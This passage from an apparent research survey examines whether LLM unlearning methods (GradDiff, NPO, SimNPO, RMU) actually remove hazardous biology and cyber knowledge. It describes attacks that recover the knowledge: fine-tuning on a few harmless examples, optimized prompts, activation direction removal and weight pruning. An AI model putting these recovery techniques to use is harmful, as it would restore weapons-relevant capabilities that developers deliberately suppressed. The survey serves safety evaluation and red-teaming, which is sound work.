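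An experiment with TRU supports the same conclusion. When Liao and colleagues removed the written refusals and left only GradDiff, the biology model's grades all fell to zero. When they removed GradDiff and kept the refusals, the average grade for general answers fell from 4.19 to 2.99. The model could therefore still write readably under gradient ascent when the ascent had a low weight (0.1) and the model was also trained on written refusals. GradDiff's benefit may come partly from its own retain loss.

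The results also depend heavily on the settings and the forget text. After unlearning 5% of TOFU, the NPO model of Liao and colleagues scored 0.441 on GSM8K, close to RMU's 0.471, while GradDiff scored 0.039 and GA 0.002. NPO can evidently preserve arithmetic in some conditions, so its formula alone doesn't explain its score of 0.00 on Qwen. But TOFU's short answers are very different from virology papers, and nobody has shown that NPO can preserve arithmetic as well when unlearning WMDP.

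The trade-off curves for SimNPO and RMU are the best evidence that tuning alone doesn't explain RMU's advantage. RMU produced more forgetting than SimNPO among the models that remained reasonably capable, across the retain weights that Fan and colleagues tried. One badly chosen retain weight therefore can't explain the difference. Their measure of forgetting even favors SimNPO, because it counts gibberish on hazardous questions as success.

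The curves don't rule out other causes. They cover SimNPO rather than NPO, and they vary the retain weight but not the learning rate or the kind of retain loss. The likelihood-lowering methods protect general ability by training on Wikipedia articles, which contain few instructions and few worked arithmetic problems. Some of the drop in IFEval and GSM8K scores could therefore come from the retain loss. Training a model on the retain loss alone, for the same number of steps, would help separate its effect from that of the forget loss.

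The objective probably makes this kind of failure likely, while the settings and the forget text determine its severity. It is therefore important to test the model's writing while choosing the settings. A team that looked only at WMDP-Bio and MMLU would see that a Qwen model had lost much of its hazardous knowledge and still scored 72% on general questions, and would have no reason to suspect that it couldn't do arithmetic. Broken writing also complicates tests with hostile prompts, because a model that produces only nonsense can't reveal much.

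## Recovering removed knowledge by fine-tuning

Models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU have all regained much of their accuracy on hazardous questions after fine-tuning. RMU models usually recovered faster than the others when the training data came from the removed subject. After fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, such as classifying film reviews, an NPO model regained much of its accuracy, but an RMU model regained almost none.

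### Hidden knowledge or new knowledge

Suppose an unlearned model scores 28% on WMDP-Bio, then 60% after someone fine-tunes it on virology papers. Unlearning may have left the knowledge in the weights and only blocked the model from using it, or it may have removed the knowledge, which the model then relearned from the papers. If the knowledge was still in the weights, a person with no dangerous documents might be able to recover it, whereas if unlearning had worked, that person would need the documents. Fine-tuning might also raise the score without teaching the model any biology, for example if the correct options tend to be worded in a certain way.

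*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning have zero mutual information with it. For example, a model that had lost the founding date of the World Health Organization would have the same weights whether the organization had begun in 1948, as it did, or in 1949, apart from random variation in training. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

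Researchers can't directly check whether a higher score after fine-tuning comes from recovered knowledge or new learning, because that would require pretraining a model on altered data. They instead limit what the fine-tuning data could teach, which makes new learning an unlikely explanation.

### Ten examples of harmless biology

One way to limit new learning is to fine-tune on text that doesn't contain the answers. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned Zephyr-7B models on 5 to 1,000 examples from the forget set, the retain set of harmless biology, or Wikipedia articles. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for these models and for DPO, their refusal-training baseline.

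| Fine-tuning data | NPO | RMU | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 29.9 | 27.9 |
| 5 forget-set examples (best result) | 47.4 | 62.4 | 57.3 |
| 10 retain-set examples | 52.7 | 61.6 | 57.0 |
| Original model, for comparison | 64.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 |

With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models fully recovered.

The most informative result comes from fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples, which restored 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed and 66% of what NPO had removed. The RMU model answered about 400 more questions about hazardous biology correctly. Ten harmless examples can't contain that many answers, so most of the recovered knowledge must have been in the weights already. The full recovery with 1,000 examples is weaker evidence, because that much biology could teach the model some useful background, and Łucki and colleagues have no score for the original Zephyr after the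 same training.

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on plain text and the NPO model on multiple-choice questions, matching the format used to unlearn each. The NPO model had learned to avoid the correct option on biology questions, so training it to choose the correct option on harmless ones came close to reversing its unlearning training. It still recovered less knowledge than the RMU model, though the difference in fine-tuning data limits the comparison.

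Fine-tuning reversed less of NPO's damage to general knowledge than of its effect on hazardous knowledge. Training on five forget-set examples restored half of the accuracy the model had lost on hazardous biology, but only a fifth of what it had lost on the general questions in MMLU (1.2 of six points).

On cybersecurity, fine-tuning on five forget-set examples raised WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 32.7% to 40.0% for NPO and from 27.7% to 41.7% for RMU, compared with 42.6% for the original model. NPO therefore regained about three quarters of its lost accuracy, and RMU regained nearly all of it. Unlearning had lowered accuracy by only 10 to 15 points, so the difference between the methods is less certain here than on biology.

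### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed a control that allows much more training. They collect independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest. After a model has unlearned all of them, they fine-tune it on most of the facts and test it on the others. If the model gets the held-out facts right, it can't have learned them from the fine-tuning data.

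Several WMDP questions can depend on the same piece of information, and others test skills rather than facts, so Deeb and Roger first made a version without most of this overlap. They also used questions about the years of twentieth-century events, and groups of MMLU subjects that share little content. For each dataset, they fine-tuned on 628 questions and tested on another 157, then repeated the experiment with a different split.

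They mainly used Llama 3 8B, and compared three ways of unlearning: GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers. For unlearning, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as plain statements, but they used multiple-choice questions for the fine-tuning and the test. They measured success with a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

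The original model goes through the same training, so any benefit from practicing the format should raise both models' accuracy. Among models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained subjects, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method and every set of facts from pretraining.

This figure slightly overstates the recovery because random guessing contributes to both accuracies. If the original model scored 65% after fine-tuning, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 57%, and its margin above chance would be 80% of the original's. With so few test questions, each accuracy also has a margin of error of up to about 5.5 points. Neither issue changes the conclusion that GradDiff and RMU left most of the facts in place.

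This failure also occurs when unlearning makes no attempt to protect general knowledge. Deeb and Roger tried unlearning without a retain loss, which turns GradDiff into plain gradient ascent, and fine-tuning could often still recover the facts. In one experiment with RMU, they made unlearning so strong that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, but fine-tuning still restored high accuracy on the dates that the model was supposed to have lost.

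Deeb and Roger also tested facts that a model had learned only recently. They fine-tuned the model on randomly generated names and birth years, then made it unlearn them. RMU's recovery rate was high again, but GradDiff's fell below 35%, so the model's accuracy after the attack was at most 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Although this is only one dataset, the result is a reason not to rely on TOFU, which also uses invented facts added by fine-tuning, to predict how well gradient ascent removes virology knowledge learned in pretraining.

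The method could miss hidden knowledge if each fact were hidden separately, because recovering some facts might not help recover the rest. Deeb and Roger tested this on a model they had built to contain hidden knowledge. They trained the first half of its layers on the birthdays until it reached 98% accuracy, froze those layers, and ran unlearning on the second half only. To encourage the hiding of individual facts, they had the model retain other birthdays of the same kind. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, but fine-tuning quickly raised it to 83%, so the method did detect hidden knowledge in this difficult, though artificial, case.

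Deeb and Roger acknowledge that failing to recover the facts wouldn't prove they were gone. Their method also can't test whether a model has lost a skill, such as writing code, because a skill doesn't divide into independent facts. This limits the method's use for cybersecurity, where many questions require reasoning about code. They didn't test NPO or SimNPO.

### When unrelated facts aren't unrelated

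These controls work only if the training data teaches nothing about the test questions. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* shows that this condition can fail. The researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, even though Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU and so had no hidden knowledge of these authors to recover.

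The researchers attribute the rise to spurious correlations in TOFU. Invented biographies tend to follow patterns, so a model could learn what a correct answer usually looks like. Deeb and Roger ran a similar check on a model that had never seen their random birthdays, and the highest accuracy they could reach was 31.2%. Random years contain no pattern to learn. WMDP questions may be more predictable than random years but less so than TOFU's biographies, so a few points of the recovery on WMDP could come from better guessing.

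This objection doesn't explain the result with ten harmless biology examples, because the smallest training set in the Phi-1.5 experiment was ten times larger and the questions all came from one artificial collection. The paper mistakenly describes Łucki and colleagues' five examples as retain-set data. They came from the forget set, so they are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the ten examples from the retain set.

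The format of the fine-tuning data also affects how quickly a model recovers. The researchers took an NPO model that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions and an RMU model that had unlearned from papers, then fine-tuned each on both formats. Models tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An attacker who doesn't know which format a developer used might therefore need more data than published experiments suggest.

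Another of their experiments raises doubts about what NPO models recover. The researchers ranked the answer options both by the scores for their letters and by the average log-probability of their text. Fine-tuning tended to restore the original accuracy when they scored the letters but not when they scored the text, particularly for NPO.

The restored exam score indicates that the NPO model still had at least some of the knowledge. To pick the right letter much more often than chance, a model must connect the question with the correct option, and a few harmless examples can't teach it those connections. But NPO had lowered the probability of the options' wording as well as their letters, and the fine-tuning evidently didn't reverse all of that. Because an attacker wants written explanations rather than letters, the restored score probably overstates how useful the model has become.

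### Recovery within sixteen steps

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods, including GradDiff and RMU but not NPO, to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn biology. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning, deleting weights and altering activations. For each method, the table shows the version of the model with the best balance between forgetting and general ability. "After attack" is the highest score from any of these attacks.

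| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Bio after attack | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |

Fine-tuning was especially effective. The attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

Damage to a model's writing is no evidence that unlearning has removed its knowledge. GradDiff ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation, as measured by MT-Bench, yet an attack restored 93% of the accuracy on hazardous questions that GradDiff had removed, compared with 70% for RMU.

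The original model gained only one point from the same attacks, but it already knew most of what the training data contained, so the small gain doesn't show that the data teaches nothing new. Some of the data came from the forget set and could have taught a good deal to a model that knew nothing about the subject. To measure how much the data teaches, researchers need a model that never had the knowledge.

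### A model that never had the knowledge

The number of training steps an unlearned model needs to regain its accuracy is a natural measure of resistance to relearning, but Deeb and Roger point out that it has no obvious baseline. If a model needs 40 steps, that number alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning recovered knowledge still in the model or taught it again. It helps to compare the number with results from the original model, which show how fast training works when nothing has been removed, and from a model pretrained without the hazardous documents, which show how fast it works when the knowledge was never there.

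Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) include both in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They ran relearning attacks on versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted the steps until WMDP-Bio accuracy passed 60%. They also attacked a model from the Deep Ignorance project, whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data. They repeated each attack three times at several learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The table gives the average number of steps. Where a model didn't reach 60% within 510 steps, the average final accuracy is in parentheses.

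| Model | Starting accuracy | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | not reached (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | not reached (49.9%) | 63 | 40 | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | not reached (50.6%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | not reached (44.4%) | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8% | – | – | not reached (47.6%) | 126 |

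At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the original model needed 20 steps, RMU 30, NPO and SimNPO 40, and GradDiff 70. The averages are consistent with a check every ten steps, so RMU and NPO differ by only one check at this rate. But RMU also needed fewer steps than NPO at 5 × 10⁻⁶, with 40 against 66. GradDiff's results are much less reliable. Its average of 223 steps has a standard deviation of 248, which fits one run that reached the limit of 510 and two that finished after about 80.

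Some of the gain in every row must be new learning rather than recovery, because the original model scored only 48.2% before the attack and every unlearned model that passes the 60% threshold has exceeded that score. The original also had to improve by about 12 points to pass. What the models learned may not all be biology. Other researchers measured about 70% for the closely related Llama-3-8B without any fine-tuning, so the original's low starting score may reflect an unfamiliar way of asking the questions, which a little training could fix.

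The learning rate can reverse a study's conclusion. At 10⁻⁶, none of the four unlearned models reached 60%, while the original model did so in 93 steps. A researcher who tried only this rate could report that all four methods resist relearning. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, all four failed within about 50 steps. Rosati and colleagues had a reason to show that earlier defenses fail, because they were proposing their own, but a real attacker would also try several learning rates.

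The filtered model is the best available baseline for a model that really lacks the knowledge. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it needed 126 steps, about two and a half times as many as GradDiff and more than five times as many as RMU. At 10⁻⁵, it had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. The unlearned models started from lower scores and still overtook it, so they had evidently kept something that made relearning easier. This agrees with the evidence from harmless training data and held-out facts.

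In-domain relearning can teach a model a lot. The filtered model's score rose from about 41% to more than 60% in 126 steps, even though its developers had tried to keep the subject out of its training. A long attack with hazardous data can therefore produce a high score whether or not unlearning worked, so that score is weak evidence that the knowledge was in the model before the attack.

The model whose training data was filtered to remove hazardous documents started at 40.8%, far above the 25% expected by chance, probably because general biology and sensible guessing are enough to answer some of the questions. Filters are imperfect, so the model may also have learned some of the hazardous material. Either way, a model that scores 25% has probably lost more than the hazardous knowledge, or has become worse at answering questions.

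This comparison is inexact because the filtered model has a different base from the Llama models. Rosati and colleagues note that its unfiltered counterpart doesn't train effectively at learning rates below 10⁻⁵, so this base may train more slowly than Llama at the same rate. A fairer comparison would include the number of steps the unfiltered counterpart needs. Still, only a large difference between the base models would account for a fivefold gap.

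GradDiff's slower recovery might mean that it removed more knowledge, or only that it left more general damage to repair, and the number of fine-tuning steps isn't enough to tell which.

### Unrelated tasks reverse the ranking

Most people fine-tune models for purposes unrelated to weapons, such as sorting customer messages or solving a particular kind of problem. Fan and colleagues therefore tested their twelve unlearning methods against both in-domain relearning, which trains the model on the forget set, and out-of-domain fine-tuning, which trains it on an ordinary task. They used three such tasks: solving arithmetic problems from GSM8K, labeling film-review sentences from SST-2 as positive or negative, and deciding whether one sentence in an MNLI pair follows from the other.

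The table shows their WMDP-Bio results for Qwen2.5-14B.

| Fine-tuning data | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 32% |
| Forget set | 69% | 79% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 60% | 32% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 70% | 35% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 53% | 36% |

After in-domain relearning, the RMU model was more accurate than the NPO model, as in the experiments by Łucki and colleagues and by Rosati and colleagues. After training on unrelated tasks, the NPO model was more accurate. Its accuracy rose by 17 to 34 points, while the RMU model's rose by 4 at most. Fan and colleagues saw the same reversal on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where GradDiff and SimNPO also resisted in-domain relearning better than RMU did.

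Fan and colleagues' GradDiff result conflicts with that of Che and colleagues, who also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct but recovered more knowledge from GradDiff than from RMU. Che and colleagues report the worst result from a set of attacks, while Fan and colleagues ran one fixed relearning procedure. The two groups also tested different unlearned models. A method that resists one way of fine-tuning may therefore fail against another.

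Fine-tuning the NPO model on MNLI, which consists of sentence pairs about everyday matters, restored slightly more accuracy on hazardous questions than fine-tuning it on virology papers did. The comparison isn't equal, because the unrelated tasks used 8,000 examples and the virology relearning only 400. But no number of MNLI's sentence pairs could teach a model virology, so this result is some of the clearest evidence that an NPO model can still hold knowledge it appears to have lost.

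Fan and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the way the two methods work suggests a reason. NPO had damaged the Qwen model's ability to answer all kinds of questions, including arithmetic. Training on any task that rewards short, sensible answers might repair this general damage and so restore the ability to answer biology questions. RMU's damage is narrower, because certain biological words in the prompt trigger it. Film reviews rarely contain those words, so training on reviews would do little to change how the model responds to them.

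This explanation also fits a result from Łucki and colleagues, who fine-tuned an RMU model on harmless biology. Such text shares much of its vocabulary with hazardous biology, and ten examples were enough to undo most of the unlearning. RMU appears to withstand training on a different subject, but not training on harmless material from the same subject. A medical school that fine-tuned an RMU model on ordinary lecture notes might unintentionally restore the hazardous knowledge, and so might a company that fine-tuned an NPO model to sort its mail.

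The Qwen results don't include the original model after the same fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the 79% for RMU was new learning. This problem doesn't affect RMU's low scores after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, because those scores barely rose.

### Quantization

Developers often compress a model after training by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values before scaling. If unlearning changed the weights only slightly, rounding them could cancel the change and bring back the original behavior. Quantization involves no training data, so any large recovery would have to come from knowledge the model still had.

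Fan and colleagues found almost no effect on WMDP-Bio. These are their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | WMDP-Bio: full precision / 8-bit / 4-bit | MMLU: full precision / 8-bit / 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 28% / 28% / 28% | 46% / 46% / 46% |
| RMU | 27% / 27% / 26% | 60% / 59% / 56% |

On Qwen2.5-14B, NPO stayed at 36% after quantization, and RMU fell from 32% to 29%. Quantization can make a model less capable, so a small drop like this doesn't mean that unlearning improved.

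With the books in MUSE, by contrast, 8-bit quantization left NPO's score for knowledge of the forgotten books at 2.1, but 4-bit quantization raised it to 30.3. RMU's score fell from 24.4 to 8.2, but its score on material it should have kept also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so quantization had damaged the model in general.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the risk of compression restoring unlearned knowledge depends on the benchmark and the unlearning method. The benchmarks may differ because unlearning changed the weights more on WMDP, so rounding couldn't cancel the changes, but they didn't test this. A developer can probably compress a WMDP-unlearned model to 4 bits without restoring its hazardous knowledge. This doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because fine-tuning restored it in the same Qwen model.

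## Recovering removed knowledge by prompts and by reading or editing activations

Researchers have also recovered supposedly removed knowledge without further training, by changing the prompt, reading the model's intermediate activations, or switching off parts of the model. In the first broad comparison, models unlearned with RMU regained all of their lost accuracy on hazardous biology, while those unlearned with NPO regained only about half. Some later experiments found NPO at least as easy to reverse as RMU, so it is disputed whether NPO removes more knowledge.

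### Why recovery without training is stronger evidence

Some of the accuracy a model regains through fine-tuning may come from new learning. But if accuracy rises when the model has had nothing to learn from, the knowledge must already have been in the weights. Łucki and colleagues therefore count unlearning as a failure if anyone can recover significant accuracy without updating the weights, or by training on data containing little or no information about the removed subject.

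This reasoning fails when a prompt gives away the answer. Diamant and colleagues dropped one automated attack because its prompts often contained clues. A single fixed prompt that works on the whole exam can't give away individual answers.

### Four tests on the same models

Łucki and colleagues ran four such tests on their Zephyr-7B models. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio and includes their refusal-trained DPO model for comparison. The original model scored 64.4%.

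| Test | Access needed | NPO | RMU | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Prompts | 29.5 | 29.9 | 27.9 |
| Optimized prompt | Weights to find it, prompts to use it | 46.0 | 53.9 | 49.0 |
| Removing activation directions | Editing activations | 45.1 | 64.7 | 50.7 |
| Pruning selected weights | Editing weights | 40.4 | 54.0 | 50.4 |
| Reading intermediate layers | Reading activations | 38.6 | 31.8 | 48.2 |

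The optimized prompt is a fixed string, found by automated search, that goes before every question. The search used only six WMDP questions, so the string can't contain the answers to the hundreds of others that the models then got right.

At each layer, the researchers compared the average activations of the original and unlearned models on hazardous text. While the unlearned model ran, they subtracted the direction, or pattern in the activations, that distinguished the two models. The RMU model then answered about 440 more questions correctly, even though subtracting a direction can't add facts.

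Pruning here meant setting to zero the few weights that matter for hazardous text but not for general questions, which were 2.0% of the weights for NPO and 0.9% for RMU. Because hazardous text guides the choice of weights, pruning could in principle pass a little information to the model, so it is slightly weaker evidence than direction removal that the knowledge was still there.

Reading an intermediate layer means applying the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to see which letter the model would output if it stopped there. The table gives the best layer for each model.

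The optimized prompt recovered 47% of the accuracy lost to NPO and 70% of the accuracy lost to RMU. Direction removal recovered 45% for NPO and all of it for RMU, while pruning recovered 31% for NPO and 70% for RMU. Reading intermediate layers was the only method that recovered more from NPO than from RMU, at 26% against 6%.

### Where each method hides the knowledge

With RMU, Łucki and colleagues recovered all the knowledge by removing directions at only the three layers that RMU edits. This fits RMU's design, since the later layers still held the knowledge and needed only usable input. With NPO, removing the direction at any single layer raised accuracy to 38% at most, so NPO's effect is spread through the model.

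An attacker can do this without the original model. When Łucki and colleagues estimated the directions by comparing the unlearned model's own activations on hazardous and harmless text, the RMU model scored 54.6% and the NPO model 49.4%. The NPO score is higher than the 45.1% they got with the original model's help, so that earlier result understated how much knowledge the NPO model had kept.

On WMDP-Cyber, direction removal and pruning each brought the RMU model back to within a percentage point of the original model's 42.6%. The NPO model started at 32.7% and reached 37.0% with an optimized prompt, but only 33.1% with pruning. Removing directions at every layer reduced the NPO model's MMLU score to chance. Removing a direction at a single layer avoided that damage and raised its WMDP-Cyber score to 35.0%.

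*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports similar results for other models that scramble representations. Direction removal and pruning often brought accuracy close to the original model's. Attacks using biology data also recovered cybersecurity knowledge, so the same mechanism may have been hiding both.

### A replication on Llama

In a 2026 replication on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing a direction raised WMDP-Bio accuracy from 26.6% to 56.4% after unlearning with NPO and from 28.0% to 53.9% after unlearning with RMU. The original model scored 73.2%, so the removal restored 64% of the accuracy lost to NPO and 57% of the accuracy lost to RMU. MMLU scores barely changed, and removing random directions had no significant effect.

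The NPO result is the best of 16 configurations. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so its regained score doesn't show that it could explain anything to an attacker. Even for RMU, in a small sample of newly correct answers, the model's written reasoning supported the answer only 40% of the time, compared with 63% for answers that had been correct all along.

The replication also tested whether unlearning is just a form of refusal, as Łucki and colleagues come close to arguing. For one variant of RMU, removing the direction that controls refusal cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero but restored no biology knowledge. Unlearning and refusal can evidently work through different mechanisms, even if similar techniques defeat both.

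### Answers that only a trained reader can find

Answers read from the intermediate layers of a model unlearned with RMU were not much more accurate than chance at any layer, which made the unlearning look thorough. But this test decodes activations with the model's own output step, which may fail to recover the answer from scrambled activations that still contain it.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show mathematically how this can happen. Let W be the matrix that turns an activation vector into a score for every possible next token. If moving the activations along a direction v raises all the scores by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. Suppose the changes differ from a common value by at most ε, and the answer to a question determines a signal μ along v. Then:

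Information about the answer in the output ≤ ε² × variance of μ

The information in the activations has a lower bound that doesn't depend on W. When ε is zero, the activations can therefore still contain the answer even though the output reveals nothing about it. The proof assumes that the noise along v is Gaussian and unrelated to the question or the answer. It shows that such hiding is possible but doesn't show that NPO or RMU causes it.

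To look for removed knowledge in unlearned Zephyr models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output step for each layer. They trained these steps on 80% of a set of hazardous biology questions with written answers and tested them on the remaining 20%. A language model graded how much each answer revealed. Models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO revealed almost nothing in their normal output but substantially more through the trained output steps. Models unlearned with RMU revealed more than any of them.

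This experiment keeps the unlearned model fixed but trains a new output step, which has over 100 million weights, on hazardous answers. Some of the hazardous knowledge in the output may therefore come from this training rather than from the unlearned model. Running the same procedure on a model that never had the knowledge would show how much.

### Optimized prompts reverse the ranking

Diamant and colleagues used the same kind of optimized prompt as Łucki and colleagues but got the opposite ranking. The MMLU scores in the last column were measured before the attack.

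| Model | Method | WMDP-Bio, before → after | Lost accuracy regained | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | NPO | 25.3 → 51.7 | 65% | 42.3 |
| | SimNPO | 45.6 → 41.4 | none | 47.4 |
| | RMU | 31.7 → 36.4 | 14% | 57.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO | 29.5 → 54.2 | 62% | 49.0 |
| | SimNPO | 26.1 → 60.1 | 79% | 37.1 |
| | RMU | 25.0 → 28.1 | 7% | 40.2 |

RMU's apparent resistance on Zephyr is misleading. Both teams attacked the same downloaded model, and Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9% after adapting their search to RMU, so the model still held the knowledge and the other team's attack missed most of it.

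Fan and colleagues also used optimized prompts, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and their results agreed with the first ranking. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted the prompts better than RMU and related methods. Among the methods that train a model to refuse or to answer like a novice, ELM had almost no resistance, while IDK+AP barely changed under the prompts. Methods that resisted prompts also tended to resist in-domain relearning, but prompt resistance was less closely linked to resistance to out-of-domain fine-tuning.

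*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) found prompts that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct give the correct letter on 60 of 100 WMDP-Bio questions after NPO, 33 after SimNPO and 31 after GradDiff. However, the search had access to the correct answers and could try thousands of prompts per question, so even a model that was guessing could have scored above the 25% expected from chance.

People with only ordinary access to a model recovered much less. Diamant and colleagues tried two attacks that work only through conversation, and neither raised the score of either NPO-trained model above 27.2%. Putting worked examples before each question didn't help either. Several of the models then scored almost exactly 24.7% whatever the examples were about, which suggests they answered every question with the same letter.

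Those low scores don't show that the knowledge was gone. On 100 harmless expert-level biology questions, worked examples lowered the Zephyr RMU model's score from 47% to about 25%, while the original model stayed at 99%. The examples seem to have triggered the scrambling. *Leak@k*, which samples many answers to each question and scores the most revealing one, has a similar weakness. NPO looks robust on WMDP by this measure, but its answers are gibberish, so sampling more of them reveals nothing.

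### Deep unlearning or general damage?

Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in the smaller recovery of knowledge from their NPO model, and suggest that gradient ascent may be a promising way to remove knowledge from the weights. They acknowledge that the NPO model also lost more of its general ability. Fan and colleagues instead suggest that methods like NPO damage a model's ability to generate text, which makes it less responsive to attacks.

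The MMLU scores after each test give some support to the second explanation. Removing directions lowered NPO's MMLU accuracy from 52.1% to 45.6% but left RMU's almost unchanged. A model that has lost that much general accuracy might do badly on hazardous biology questions even if unlearning had removed none of that knowledge.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose damage reduces above-chance accuracy on WMDP-Bio by the same proportion as on MMLU, where the original model scored 58.1%. With all its biology intact, a model would then score

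25 + 39.4 × (MMLU after the test − 25) / 33.1

| Test | Model | MMLU after the test | Expected WMDP-Bio with all knowledge intact | Measured WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing directions | NPO | 45.6 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| | RMU | 57.3 | 63.4 | 64.7 |
| | DPO | 46.7 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| Pruning | NPO | 50.0 | 54.8 | 40.4 |
| | RMU | 56.5 | 62.5 | 54.0 |
| | DPO | 50.4 | 55.2 | 50.4 |

After direction removal, the NPO model scored 19 points below the original model on WMDP-Bio. Damage could account for 15 of those points, which leaves 4 unexplained. Pruning leaves 14 unexplained. But pruning also leaves a gap of more than 8 points for the RMU model, which demonstrably kept all its knowledge, so pruning recovers less than direction removal does.

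Other results suggest that damage isn't the whole explanation. The DPO model had a lower MMLU score than the NPO model before any attack, yet it regained more in all four tests. Diamant and colleagues attacked a heavily damaged NPO version of Zephyr that reached 51.7%, higher than the 46.0% that Łucki and colleagues got from a less damaged one. The 51.7% score also exceeds the 46% that the calculation predicts for that model, so the formula isn't a strict ceiling.

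"The model writes badly" is also too general an explanation, because answering multiple-choice questions requires no writing. Bad writing could still protect a model from optimized prompts, because the search for those prompts depends partly on the text the model produces. It can't explain resistance to pruning or direction removal in the same way.

Other results count against the claim that NPO removes knowledge deeply. Łucki and colleagues recovered more from the NPO model when they estimated the directions differently, and recovery was larger for NPO than for RMU in the Llama replication. Fine-tuning on unrelated sentence pairs also restored most of an NPO model's biology score on Qwen2.5-14B. These results show that NPO left a great deal of knowledge in place, though it may have removed some.

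GradDiff shows how easily damage can pass for removal. In the Llama replication, removing directions produced no confirmed recovery from a GradDiff model, which might have suggested thorough unlearning. But the model was at chance on MMLU, and fine-tuning it on arithmetic raised both its MMLU and WMDP-Bio scores to about 54%. (The same training took RMU to 69.5%, unlike on Qwen, so RMU doesn't always withstand unrelated fine-tuning.)

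### An experiment that could settle it

To test whether NPO removed knowledge or only damaged the model, researchers could damage a model whose knowledge is known to be intact, such as the Zephyr RMU model, whose full score returns when directions are removed. They could run NPO on it with texts from an unrelated subject, such as law, until its MMLU score and its writing were as poor as those of the NPO biology model. If its WMDP-Bio score was still near chance, they could then repeat the four tests. Recovery as low as the NPO biology model's would mean that damage is enough to explain the resistance to recovery. Near-complete recovery would suggest that NPO had removed something. Running the same tests on a model pretrained without hazardous biology would show what results to expect when there is nothing to recover.

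Activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while both process the same question, could help locate knowledge that remains after unlearning. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applies this method to unlearning. If the original Zephyr's later layers could answer hazardous questions from the NPO model's activations, the knowledge must have survived in the NPO model's earlier layers. If they failed on hazardous questions but succeeded on harmless ones, general damage would be an unlikely explanation for the failure.

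## Variants of NPO trained to resist relearning

Several teams have added terms to NPO's loss to stop fine-tuning from bringing back the removed knowledge. In their own short tests, the new models recovered much less of that knowledge than plain NPO models did, and usually lost at most two more points on MMLU. Most of the advantage disappeared in longer attacks.

### Training against one step of relearning

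Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is an older technique that searches for weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply it to unlearning, because a relearning attack is itself a change to the weights. Their objective is

Total loss = [largest F(θ + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ] + λR(θ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights, δ (delta) for a change to them, and ρ (rho) for the greatest length that change can have. F is the NPO forget loss and R the retain loss. Each training step has four parts:

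1. Compute the gradient of F.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises F fastest, as a simulated attack.
3. Compute the gradient of F again at that point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with this second gradient and the retain gradient.

For a small ρ, this is almost the same as adding ρ times the length of F's gradient to the loss, so training favors flat regions.

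The researchers trained Zephyr-7B to unlearn biology, then fine-tuned it on a few random samples from the forget set. They report one minus accuracy, which the table converts into accuracy. Each score after relearning is an average over five attacks.

| Method | WMDP-Bio before | After 20 samples | After 60 samples | After 20 samples, three passes | MMLU before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
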